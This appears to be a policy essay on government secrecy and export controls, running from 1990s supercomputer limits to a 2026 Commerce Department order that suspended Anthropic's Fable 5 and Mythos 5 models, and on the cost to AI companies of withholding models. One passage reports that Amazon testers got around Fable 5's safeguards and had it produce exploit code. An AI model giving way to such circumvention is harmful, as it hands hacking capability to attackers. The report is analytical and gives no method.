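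Buyers sometimes evaded the rules. Russia obtained 16 IBM computers without the required licences and installed them at the laboratory where Soviet scientists had designed their hydrogen bomb. After two years of negotiation, it moved them to a commercial computing centre in the same town. A Hong Kong distributor sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a Chinese military research institute, and the United States got it back in 1997. Congress then required officials to inspect fast computers after delivery, but in January 2002 they had a backlog of about 700.

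Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), criticised both the controls and the way officials relaxed them. *Export Controls* (1998) found that the Stanford study behind the 1996 relaxation lacked evidence that fast computers had become uncontrollable. In December 2000 GAO concluded that clustering had made the system ineffective and that MTOPS was an outdated measure. *Export Controls* (2002) called for more thorough analysis of raising the threshold to 190,000 MTOPS, because the government had justified the change mainly by how easily buyers could get such machines. These positions are consistent, because wide availability shows that a control will fail, but officials still need to know what an adversary can do with the machines so that the armed forces can prepare.

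Industry argued that foreign firms would take any sales that American firms lost and use the profits to overtake them. The evidence for this was weaker than it was for satellite images, since American firms dominated the world computer market. The immediate stakes were also small. In 2004 the United States exported $780 million of computers and components to China, about 3% of its worldwide exports of these goods, and that year's licence applications for China covered only about $35 million of equipment, technology and software. Companies had more reason to worry about the future, because they paid for new designs out of current sales. Senator Jon Kyl replied that the United States should not arm countries that threatened it, whatever the commercial benefit.

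In January 2001 Clinton supported ending the limits on fast computers because they lacked a meaningful standard, but a 1997 law required him to keep them. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing that law.

It is hard to say how much advantage these limits gave. The Soviet bloc's computing was very poor when the bloc collapsed, partly because of CoCom, though central planning would have held it back anyway. In the 1990s the longest interval between increases in the computer speed limit was about three and a half years, and a country that could not wait for the next increase could often build a cluster instead.

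### What stayed secret

Simulating a nuclear explosion accurately requires both a fast computer and data from real tests. Only a few countries have carried out such tests, and they keep the data classified. Scientists designed the first atomic bombs with slide rules, and by the 2000s a country could design a simple weapon with computers sold in shops. For advanced weapons, secrecy about the test data probably mattered more than the limits on computers. Companies sold millions of chips and constantly improved them, but there was no commercial market for the data.

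Government spy satellites had no commercial customers either. Their best resolution remained classified while companies went from selling 1-metre pictures to selling 25-centimetre ones. Foreign governments could learn more from these pictures about what any satellite might see, but not how much better the American spy satellites were. Some of the secrecy had little to do with protecting an advantage. In 2010, the Federation of American Scientists' *Export Control Policy as a Guide to Secrecy Reform* noted that the total cost of CORONA, a CIA spy-satellite programme that ended in 1972, was still classified. No company was losing sales because the figure was secret, though historians might have wanted it.

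## What happened when the US government restricted commercial AI models in 2026?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two AI models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. It used the same kind of export licensing power that the US government had used in the 1990s to keep fast computers away from certain countries. Anyone had been able to use Fable 5, while Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, had gone to a small group of partners defending computer systems against hackers. Within hours of the department's letter, no customer in any country, including Americans, could use either model.

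### The voluntary framework

The Trump administration had promised not to interfere with the AI industry. Then in April Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking to sell to everyone, and officials began work on an executive order. An early draft gave the government 90 days with a new model before release. The White House invited technology executives to the signing but cancelled it hours beforehand, reportedly after calls from its former AI adviser, David Sacks, and others. According to Lawfare, a site about national security law, the loudest complaint was that reviews would slow American companies in the race with China. A narrower legal worry was that a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement.

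On 2 June, President Trump signed a version of the order that allowed for 30 days of government access before release instead of 90. The director of the NSA decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building will qualify. It may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and it may help officials choose those partners. Because this access comes before even a limited release, the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

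A developer can decline all of this. The order's section on frontier models, as published by the White House, authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, the White House also said on social media that it was not conducting oversight of AI models, because that would chill free speech and innovation. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, saw the order as formalising what companies already did when they gave computer-security teams a model before its public release.

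### How an export rule stopped sales at home

Ten days after the order, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It immediately required the company to have a licence to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever that person lived. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply.

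Americans lost access even though the letter did not forbid sales to them, because export rules also cover foreigners inside the United States, through "deemed exports". Lutnick treated a foreigner's use of the model as a deemed export, so an answer to a French engineer in Boston would count as an export to France. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explained that day that the company could be sure of obeying only by switching off both models for everyone. Anthropic's older models stayed on sale.

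Lutnick could act so quickly because he used an "is informed" letter, in which officials tell a single company that it now needs a licence. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation, and the department had used them before to block sales of advanced chips to China. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the action and had not needed to.

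### What the government feared

Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud suppliers, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards while testing it. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes two accounts of what this meant. According to Sacks, the technique could help make a cyber weapon work, and the government resorted to export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic says the flaws were minor and already known.

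Anthropic later reported that every model it tried could produce the same exploit code, including its own small model, Haiku 4.5, and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If so, the ability described in Amazon's report was already available abroad, and the government would have had little reason to restrict it under a test like NOAA's for satellite pictures. But officials may have worried less about those flaws than about what else a foreign intelligence service could extract from Fable 5. The model has all of Mythos 5's hacking ability behind its filters, and Anthropic acknowledges that no company can make those filters perfect. Still, nobody had found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour, and a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it before its release.

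Anthropic and the government were also already in conflict. Earlier in the year the company had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Two days after Lutnick's letter, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth posted that events kept proving him right to have kicked the company "out of our building" (Fortune, 2026). Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability. It is hard to know how much this hostility influenced the decision, though OpenAI's experience two weeks later suggests the worry about hacking was real.

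### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. One lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when a product might reach the military intelligence services of particular countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using these provisions to cover every foreigner in the world.

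It is also doubtful that a customer who uses Fable 5 receives any controlled technology, because the weights never leave Anthropic's control. The department published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export, and the industry has relied on them since. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests its members thought the department lacked that power.

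Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best reply, that distillation lets a rival extract some of the technology through access alone, as Anthropic has complained Chinese companies do. The essay finds this argument weak because the export rules already deal with a similar case. A company in the United States may give a foreigner the machine-readable version of a program without this counting as a deemed export, even though a skilled person can laboriously work back from it to the source code.

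The government would have had a stronger case if it had restricted only the weights. That would hardly have affected customers, but it would have shut out Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might have been needed to fix the safeguards.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. The withdrawal may leave the judge with nothing to decide, just as the government had often lifted secrecy orders before a court could rule on them.

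### What ended the withdrawal

Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June he dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. His reason, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), was that talks with the company had "yielded significant progress". On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

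| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Everyone | Selected partners | Unreleased |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers | Unreleased |
| 26 June | No customers | Listed US organisations | A few partners known to the government |
| 1 July | Everyone | Listed US organisations | A few partners known to the government |

Mythos 5 was the more dangerous model, but it came back before Fable 5, presumably because only Mythos 5 had few enough users for officials to approve them by name.

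In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick attributed the final decision to his department's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. Since 12 June, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company had also made promises, of which DW lists three from a letter that Reuters saw: to look for security risks and deal with them, to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

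Anthropic's promises to the government seem more important than the filter. The dispute was about one technique for bypassing one model's safeguards, but it ended with Anthropic offering the government expanded early access to any future model that advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Anthropic also promised to provide a large allocation of computing power and to assign staff to work alongside the government's testers.

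### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had asked for this. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default". On 8 July the administration cleared the model for a broad launch.

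Officials needed no letter or statute for this, just as in April they had needed only a request to get satellite companies to withhold pictures of the Middle East. OpenAI had good reason to agree, because the government had just forced its main competitor to withdraw two models.

### What it cost and who paid

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and all of them lost it for almost three weeks. Nobody seems to have published a figure for the lost sales. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated the effect on Anthropic's planned share sale. Its pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's value was about $627 billion during the ban and about $720 billion once it ended, while its middle estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. These are forecasts from a model, so they reflect what investors might have feared more than what anyone lost. The share sale went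 ahead in the autumn.

Computer-security teams lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems, and Axios reports that the withdrawal also weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. More than 80 security executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. The new filter still slightly inconveniences ordinary programmers, because it blocks harmless requests more often during coding and debugging.

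The lasting damage may be to trust in American suppliers. Tech Policy Press' *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* describes alarm among foreign governments about depending on models that the US government can switch off without warning. Foreign customers who move to Chinese open-weight models avoid that risk, and American companies lose the revenue from them.

### Licensing in practice

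In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government now effectively licenses frontier models. Officials set the standard a model must meet, help decide who gets it early and tell the company when it may release it to the public. Congress never gave them this role. Companies take part because they know what happened to Anthropic, so he thinks the framework is "voluntary" in name only. Conner accepts that another administration might have acted similarly over Mythos. He wants Congress to grant the government a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

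The administration's order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the disclaimer covers only the section on frontier models, and Lutnick acted under an older export law. The administration can therefore maintain that its framework requires no licence, although Anthropic needed one from 12 June.

For a company planning a launch, Conner's description seems closer to the truth than the White House's, although two companies in one month are not much evidence of a permanent system. The arrangement is also harder to deal with than an ordinary licence. Under a licensing law, an applicant would normally know what test to pass, how long the decision will take and where to appeal. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a law of roughly this kind, which would let the government block dangerous models but protect against political favouritism.

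Officials completed the framework in early August and declined to publish it. Only the participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, would learn the details, according to AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. Conner (2026) pointed out in an October Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions*, that the public still did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to its text, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

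There is a reasonable argument for keeping some of this secret. If the government published its test of hacking ability, adversaries would learn what American officials worry about, and a company could train its model to score just below the threshold. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes keeping the tests classified but publishing a simple screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether they face a review. The security benefit of hiding the procedure is less clear.

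### What stayed hidden

The withdrawal affected only access, one of the four layers of secrecy. The existence of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was already public knowledge, and Anthropic had described how strong they were. The training method stayed secret, as it had been before the letter. The letter did not stop Anthropic's American staff from using both models, so for two weeks the company's most capable released models were available only inside it.

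The restriction probably made the models more famous. Lutnick's letter drew attention to Fable 5 by revealing that the US government considered it dangerous in foreign hands, much as the secrecy order had drawn attention to the Seattle inventors' scrambler. Anthropic announced the letter the same evening, Reuters saw a copy on the Monday, and Bloomberg published it on the Tuesday.

### Proposals to classify frontier AI

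There is no public record of any government classifying a commercial AI model or the methods used to train one. This is good evidence that no model on sale has been classified, since customers would notice if one disappeared. It is weaker evidence about unreleased models, because a company under a classification agreement would not be free to disclose it.

Supporters of stricter controls argue that access controls come too late. Once a company has released a model, its rivals can distill it, and once it has published a training method, anyone with enough chips can use it. If officials classified the method early, an adversary would have to rediscover it, which would take time. Supporters also point out that governments usually act only after a disaster. The United States created its federal aviation agency after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. The country could recover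 from that, but perhaps not from losing control of an AI system more capable than any human.

In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects security officials to find openly available AI increasingly intolerable because it strengthens the country's enemies, and many other people to find the likely restrictions almost as bad. He sees the June events as early clashes between these two views and attributes them more to hurried decisions than to malice. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, raises the concern that decisions about who may use the best models are moving out of public political debate with little notice.

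Classification would also be much harder on the companies than the June restrictions were. Most staff at AI companies have no security clearance, as a critic complains in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, and many are foreign. If the government classified the training method behind Heron, Larkfield's imaginary model, Larkfield would have to take many of its researchers off the work until they were cleared, and might lose some to competitors abroad. Since Larkfield built Heron with its own money, the government would probably need either a new law or Larkfield's agreement, and the agreement might be easier to get after June 2026.

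## How often have governments kept commercial technologies secret, and what decided it?

Classifying frontier AI would make sense only if the secret lasted long enough to justify the cost. Earlier cases offer some evidence on whether it would. A case here means a government's attempt to hide or restrict a technology that had private customers or was about to have them.

The rule excludes the hydrogen bomb and spy satellites, which nobody could buy, and the Clipper chip, which the government wanted people to buy. It includes KMS Fusion's fuel pellet only because the company hoped to sell energy. The limits on satellite pictures of Israel count as part of the general limits on satellite pictures, which leaves fifteen cases. The third column uses the four layers of secrecy: existence, strength, method and access.

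| Technology | What the government restricted | Which layer held | For how long | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor manufacture (1952) | Proceedings of a meeting for licensees | None, as licensees learned the method at once | Unclear | Publication as a manual |
| Diamond press (1955) | The inventor's use and disclosure of it | Method | About 5 years | De Beers made its own diamonds |
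| Rubber-based explosive (1956) | The inventor's disclosure | Method | 1 year | The order ended |
| Gas centrifuge (1960) | Designs and know-how | Method, for the best machines | About 15 years | Khan took the designs |
| Radar-absorbing tiles (before 1970) | Disclosure to civilian engineers | Existence, then method | Existence to 1970, patent to 1975 | The government lifted both limits |
| Laser-fusion pellet (1970) | Patent and disclosure | Method | 4 years | The government lifted its order |
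| Crypto AG's machines (1970) | Knowledge that they were weak | Strength | 50 years, with growing suspicion | Journalists published a leaked history |
| Public-key cryptography (1973) | GCHQ's working methods | Existence and method | 3 to 4 years | Independent rediscovery |
| Differential cryptanalysis (1974) | IBM's knowledge of the attack | Existence and method | 16 years | Independent rediscovery |
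| Voice scrambler (1978) | Patent and disclosure | Method | About 6 months | The government lifted its order |
| Civilian GPS (1990) | Accuracy | Access | 10 years on paper, 5 or 6 against capable users | The president ended it |
| Encryption exports (1992) | Key length | None, as strong ciphers were available abroad | 8 years on paper | The government dropped most limits |
| Fast computers (1992) | Exports above a set speed | Access, briefly | 3.5 years at most for any one limit | Ordinary chips overtook the limits |
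| Satellite pictures (1994) | Sharpness | Access, at first | 26 years on paper, fewer in practice | Foreign suppliers caught up |
| SILEX (2001) | Details of the process | Method | 25 years so far | Still in force |

Two episodes from 2026 are too recent to score. The Commerce Department kept Fable 5 from its customers for almost three weeks, and satellite companies were still withholding some Middle East images in November. Both episodes restricted only access, and officials could repeat either.

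### One success or eight

If success means that the secret has not come out, SILEX is the only success among the fifteen cases. Crypto AG comes closest among the rest, because the proof about its machines came out two years after the CIA gave up control of the company.

Officials seldom need a secret to last for ever, though. They want lead time, which Quist says lasts until an adversary discovers the information, steals it, learns it through someone's mistake or reads it after declassification. A more forgiving definition counts an attempt as a success if it kept others out for at least five years. The centrifuge, SILEX, Crypto AG and differential cryptanalysis clearly pass. Four more cases might pass. The diamond press and GPS are close to the five-year threshold, it is unclear when the secrecy around the radar tiles began, and it is hard to say when foreign satellite pictures became good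 enough to matter.

| Definition of success | Cases that clearly pass | Cases that might pass, including the clear ones |
|---|---|---|
| Still secret | 1 | 1 |
| At least 10 years | 4 | 6 |
| At least 5 years | 4 | 8 |
| At least 3 years | 9 | 11 |
| At least 1 year | 10 | 12 |

How long secrecy must last to count as a success depends on how fast the technology goes out of date. Quist mentions an estimate of about five years for some conventional weapons technology. A recipe for training AI models probably goes out of date faster, so even one year of secrecy could be valuable, and most of the attempts kept their technology secret for at least that long.

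These durations overstate the effect of secrecy because they count all the time until someone else got the technology, including time rivals would have needed anyway. Union Carbide's forecasts put the time that secrecy added at two or three years for a country with some industry, so by that measure even the centrifuge might fail the five-year test.

### Why the count is not a base rate

None of these fractions gives the odds for the next attempt. The cases are known because an inventor complained to Congress, a source talked to a newspaper or an archive obtained old files. Failures tend to leave such records, and a perfectly kept secret would leave none. Few of the secrecy orders now in force bind private inventors, but a few dozen hidden successes among those that do would reverse the result.

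Some secrets may also have ended earlier than the table shows, because a foreign intelligence service that stole a design would not announce it.

The government itself ended three of the short attempts, on the explosive, the fuel pellet and the scrambler. There is no sign that the secrets had got out first, so we don't know how long they would have lasted. Without these three, between four and eight of the remaining twelve attempts lasted five years. The cases are also not independent. Three are nuclear and fall under one unusually strict law, and two of those are among the four clear successes.

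The closest thing to a complete set of cases comes from the Second World War. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied the more than 11,000 secrecy orders that the Patent Office issued between 1940 and 1945, covering about one application in 25. Many concerned ordinary commercial fields. Of the synthetic resin and rubber applications that later became patents, 29% had received an order.

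To find out whether the secrets held, Gross took words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents and looked for them in other patents and in books. They were rare until the war ended, which is good evidence that short, broad secrecy can work on private companies in wartime. It is weaker evidence about spies, who do not publish what they learn. The Patent Office cancelled nearly all the orders on 30 November 1945, leaving fewer than 800, mostly on nuclear work. Adding each order to the fifteen cases would therefore give a misleading result, because almost all of them would fail the five-year test simply because the war was over.

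### How long experts expect secrets to last

A task force of the Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the US Defense Department, guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average, and warned against relying on more than one year for anything vital. Its members included Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, so they knew the secrecy system well, but they gave no data for the estimate. They also thought that nobody had ever managed to hide a truly important discovery, such as the fact that an atomic bomb can work.

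Vannevar Bush, who ran American military research during the war, had rejected this kind of pessimism in 1948. Quist quotes him as saying it "flies in the face of the facts", because the United States had kept its work on detecting submarines with sound pulses secret for years.

The early history of nuclear physics, which Quist covers in another chapter, *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, gives some support to both views. In March and April 1939, groups in three countries independently measured how many neutrons a splitting uranium nucleus releases, so no government could have hidden that number for long. But American scientists later withheld their accurate measurements of how carbon absorbs neutrons. German scientists had got this wrong, dropped carbon as a reactor material and did not learn of their mistake during the war.

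The difference may be that many people were racing to make the first measurement, while the Germans thought they already had the second. Demand made a similar difference between the two secrets in cryptography.

Some kinds of knowledge are also easier to keep secret than others. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) argued that the most important fact about a technology is probably "its very existence", since other governments that know it exists can start their own programmes with confidence. Practical know-how is harder to pass on, because people mostly learn it by working alongside those who have it. The Defense Science Board similarly thought secrecy worked best close to design and production, and least well for research.

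Hathaway's 2021 law review article, *Secrecy's End*, proposes declassifying nearly everything after ten years, because older information rarely has much strategic value. She would exempt nuclear secrets and the names of living informants, and would let an independent board extend secrecy for intelligence methods still in use. In all four clear successes, secrecy lasted longer than ten years. Those cases would plausibly fit her exceptions, but an ordinary commercial technology would not.

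### What secrecy costs the side that keeps it

A delay is useful only if it slows the adversary more than it slows the country keeping the secret. Quist cites an estimate that security can account for up to half the cost of a classified development project. Mistakes may do even more damage, because fewer people check the work. In 1912 and 1913 the British navy, deciding in secret, chose an inferior system for aiming its guns and suffered for it at the Battle of Jutland. The Defense Science Board credited openness with a large increase in the American lead in computers and microwave electronics after the government released its wartime research in 1946.

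Gross found that companies that had received many secrecy orders moved their patenting into other fields, an effect that lasted until at least 1960. Later inventors also built less on patents that had been secret for a long time. Large companies were harmed less, and Gross suggests that established firms may even gain when secrecy holds back their competitors. That may be one reason to expect the leading AI companies to resist classification less than start-ups would.

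*Secret Innovation*, a study of American intelligence projects, argues that secrecy has a benefit, because only secret organisations can pursue some ideas that look too risky or controversial at the start. Its cases include the highly successful CORONA spy satellite and the CIA's disgraceful attempts at mind control. Private AI companies already take large risks in the open, so this benefit would probably be small for them.

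### Does frontier AI meet the conditions for success?

Five conditions seem to favour secrecy: a product that does not reveal the secret, few producers, no foreign supplier, the state as the main buyer, and staff bound by security clearances. Nobody seems to have tested these conditions on a large set of cases, and with four clear successes any pattern could be due to chance. Frontier AI meets the first condition fairly well, partly meets the second and third, and fails the last two.

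All four long-lived secrets concerned something that customers could not see in the product. In a survey from 2000 cited by Hathaway, American firms likewise rated secrecy as especially important for protecting new processes. An AI company can sell access to a model without revealing its training method, but this exposes the model to testing and distillation. A company that keeps the model internal avoids this exposure but may still want credit for it. OpenAI publicized a model capable of gold-medal results in mathematics that, as AI Frontiers noted in 2025, it would not release for months.

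The number of producers matters because officials can watch a few companies closely, as they did with the centrifuge. Frontier AI looks similar at the top, where a handful of American companies lead and the government can deal with each of them. Below the top, it looks more like the computer market of the 1990s, when ordinary products kept overtaking the export limits. Having few producers is not enough on its own, since GPS had only one and civilians still found a way around the restriction on its accuracy.

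Foreign supply is a common reason for controls to fail, but allies can sometimes prevent this by cooperating. The centrifuge agreement worked for about fifteen years even though the Germans and Dutch had their own programmes, and Australia helped to protect SILEX. The National Academies wanted restrictions on university research only where the United States was the sole source, or where other friendly sources had equally secure controls. The technology also had to be developing quickly, have military uses and give the Soviet Union a significant advantage soon.

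Frontier AI plausibly meets those other three requirements, with China in place of the Soviet Union. It is doubtful that it passes the sole-source test, because Chinese companies sell capable models and give some of them away. According to Anthropic, one of those models reproduced the exploit code that prompted the June restrictions. But no foreign company is known to match the best American models, so a secret might last for months where the American lead is largest.

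A government that buys most of a company's output can set its terms, as the Air Force did with the radar tiles. The government is not the main buyer of frontier AI, and Anthropic went ahead with its share sale in the same year that the government blacklisted it. Being the main buyer may matter less than it seems, though, because the state was not the main buyer of enriched uranium either. It controlled that industry through licences, and Crypto AG through secret ownership. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic showed that export law can give officials similar control over an AI company, at least until a court rules on it.

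Clearances limit who knows a secret and determine what happens to anyone who reveals it. Quist estimates that the chance of a leak reaching an adversary rises in proportion to the number of people who know. For conversations that outsiders overhear, the chance seems to rise with the square of that number, because everyone in a project talks to everyone else. In the 1960s, about 33 times as many Americans had held clearances for gaseous diffusion as for centrifuges. By this reasoning, diffusion was about 33 times as exposed to spies among its staff and about 1,100 times as exposed to careless talk, if people in both programmes behaved alike.

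Without clearances, AI companies still have many of the government's tools for protecting secrets, including restricted access, confidentiality agreements and criminal law against stealing trade secrets. Hathaway points out that the companies' versions are weaker. A company can fire someone but cannot end their career by withdrawing a clearance, and prosecutors must show that the company took reasonable steps to protect the information. A Boeing engineer convicted in 2009 had kept more than 300,000 pages of company documents at home and passed aerospace technology to China for decades.

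AI companies have already had trouble with leaks, as a press account of their unreleased models showed in November 2026. Clearances would probably reduce leaks, but the Defense Science Board heard in 1970 that secret laboratories were struggling to recruit the best scientists. If the government let only 600 people know how Larkfield trained its imaginary model Heron, a leak would be less likely, but Larkfield would have to build Heron's successor with those 600.

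## Can an AI company afford to keep its best model for itself?

Governments often failed to keep commercial technologies secret because companies wanted to sell them. An AI company that chooses to withhold its best model gives up the sales it would have made. Anthropic had to publish detailed accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, so it is now possible to roughly estimate the cost.

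### Two tests

Suppose Larkfield has finished Heron and already sells older models. Its researchers can use Heron whether or not customers can, so withholding it gives Larkfield only the extra value of being the sole user. Rivals can't use Heron for their own research or distill it, the chips that would have served its customers are free for experiments, and staff avoid the work of preparing a release.

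Let V be this extra value over some period, R the revenue Larkfield would have if it sold Heron, and s the share of that revenue it loses by withholding. Withholding is profitable if

V > s × R

If Larkfield would earn $1 billion a quarter with Heron on the market and 20% less without it, withholding Heron is worthwhile only if being its sole user is worth more than $200 million a quarter.

Much of V comes later, for example when Heron helps to build a better successor, and Larkfield has to pay its bills until then. Let K be the cash it has plus any new money it can raise, and B the bills that fall due, including computing it has already agreed to buy. Larkfield stays solvent if

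(1 − s) × R + K ≥ B

Here (1 − s) × R is the income from the company's older models. A company can pass one test and fail the other. Larkfield could withhold Heron at a loss for years if investors kept funding it, or it could run out of cash just before keeping Heron secret became very profitable.

### Anthropic's third quarter of 2026

Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million between July and September 2026, on revenue of $17.0 billion and operating expenses of $17.5 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge on notes that had risen in value.

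Nobody outside Anthropic can say how much revenue it would have lost by withholding its newest model for the whole quarter. The scenarios below assume that it would have lost 10, 20 or 30% of its revenue and that its costs would have stayed the same.

| Assumed share of revenue lost | Revenue lost in the quarter | Operating loss in the quarter | Revenue lost in a year at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
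| None | 0 | $0.6 billion | 0 |
| 10% | $1.7 billion | $2.3 billion | $6.8 billion |
| 20% | $3.4 billion | $4.0 billion | $13.6 billion |
| 30% | $5.1 billion | $5.7 billion | $20.3 billion |

Anthropic made a profit of about $2.5 billion in the quarter by its own adjusted measure, which excludes stock-based pay and the charges for an employee donation scheme. That would have covered a 10% loss of revenue but not a 20% loss.

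Costs would probably have fallen too. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the quarter on computing under short-term contracts, which it says costs significantly more than computing under its multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). With fewer customers, it could have dropped this computing first, and dropping about two-thirds of it would have made up for a 20% loss of revenue. However, a company that withholds a model to speed up its research would presumably rather give those chips to its researchers, in which case the chips' value belongs in V.

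### Could the money last until 2030?

Anthropic had committed itself to about $895 billion of future spending by early November, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Much of this falls due a long time from now. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion is due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026, that about $447.5 billion falls before the end of 2030, and that nearly all the rest runs from 2031 to 2045. Some of the contracts oblige Anthropic to pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it. (An amended filing on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) notes, but the earlier figures will do here.)

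These commitments average about $105 billion a year until 2030, while Anthropic's sales at the third-quarter pace come to $68 billion a year. So Anthropic needs to raise capital or increase its sales even if it releases every model.

Anthropic has plenty of capital. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. It then received about $91.6 billion from its public share sale and $26.0 billion from shares it sold privately to seven technology companies, before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Together, these amounts total about $264 billion.

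The remaining bills are harder to estimate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) puts first-half 2026 computing and infrastructure expenses at $8.9 billion. Subtracting this from total operating expenses leaves about $8 billion for everything else, or $16 billion a year. If those costs stay level, Anthropic's bills through 2030 come to about $516 billion.

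The next table assumes that sales never rise above the third-quarter pace and that Anthropic spends all its capital.

| Assumed share of revenue lost | Sales, October 2026 to December 2030 | Money left at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $288 billion | $36 billion |
| 10% | $259 billion | $7 billion |
| 20% | $231 billion | −$21 billion |
| 30% | $202 billion | −$50 billion |

If its revenue stopped growing, Anthropic could afford to lose about an eighth of it by withholding models. Zero growth is a very pessimistic assumption, since revenue rose 47% in the third quarter alone. If revenue settled only 25% above the third-quarter level, Anthropic could afford even the 30% loss.

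Anthropic could end up paying less or more than its total commitments. About $214 billion of the total comes from arrangements that either allow termination or depend on conditions that haven't yet been met. The total leaves out another $150–175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay over time under arrangements with no fixed amount. Its other costs will surely rise if it keeps hiring.

Withholding one model for a few quarters is therefore affordable. Even a 30% loss for a whole year would use up less than a tenth of Anthropic's capital. But withholding could stop the company's growth. Anthropic warned in its filing that "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, as quoted in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026).

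OpenAI, by contrast, had revenue of $6.7 billion and an operating loss of $12.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. Losing 30% of that revenue would have increased the loss by $2.0 billion, or about a sixth. A company that already depends on investors' money has less to lose immediately by withholding a model. But OpenAI had promised its investors extremely fast growth, so it might have trouble raising its next funding round.

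### What is it worth to be the only user?

OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of its human staff, and that the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Liberty (2026), in *Living One Model Ahead*, adds that researchers who ran experiments were each running more than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI also said its models had become an "automated research intern" that could, with some steering, do a well-defined task that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

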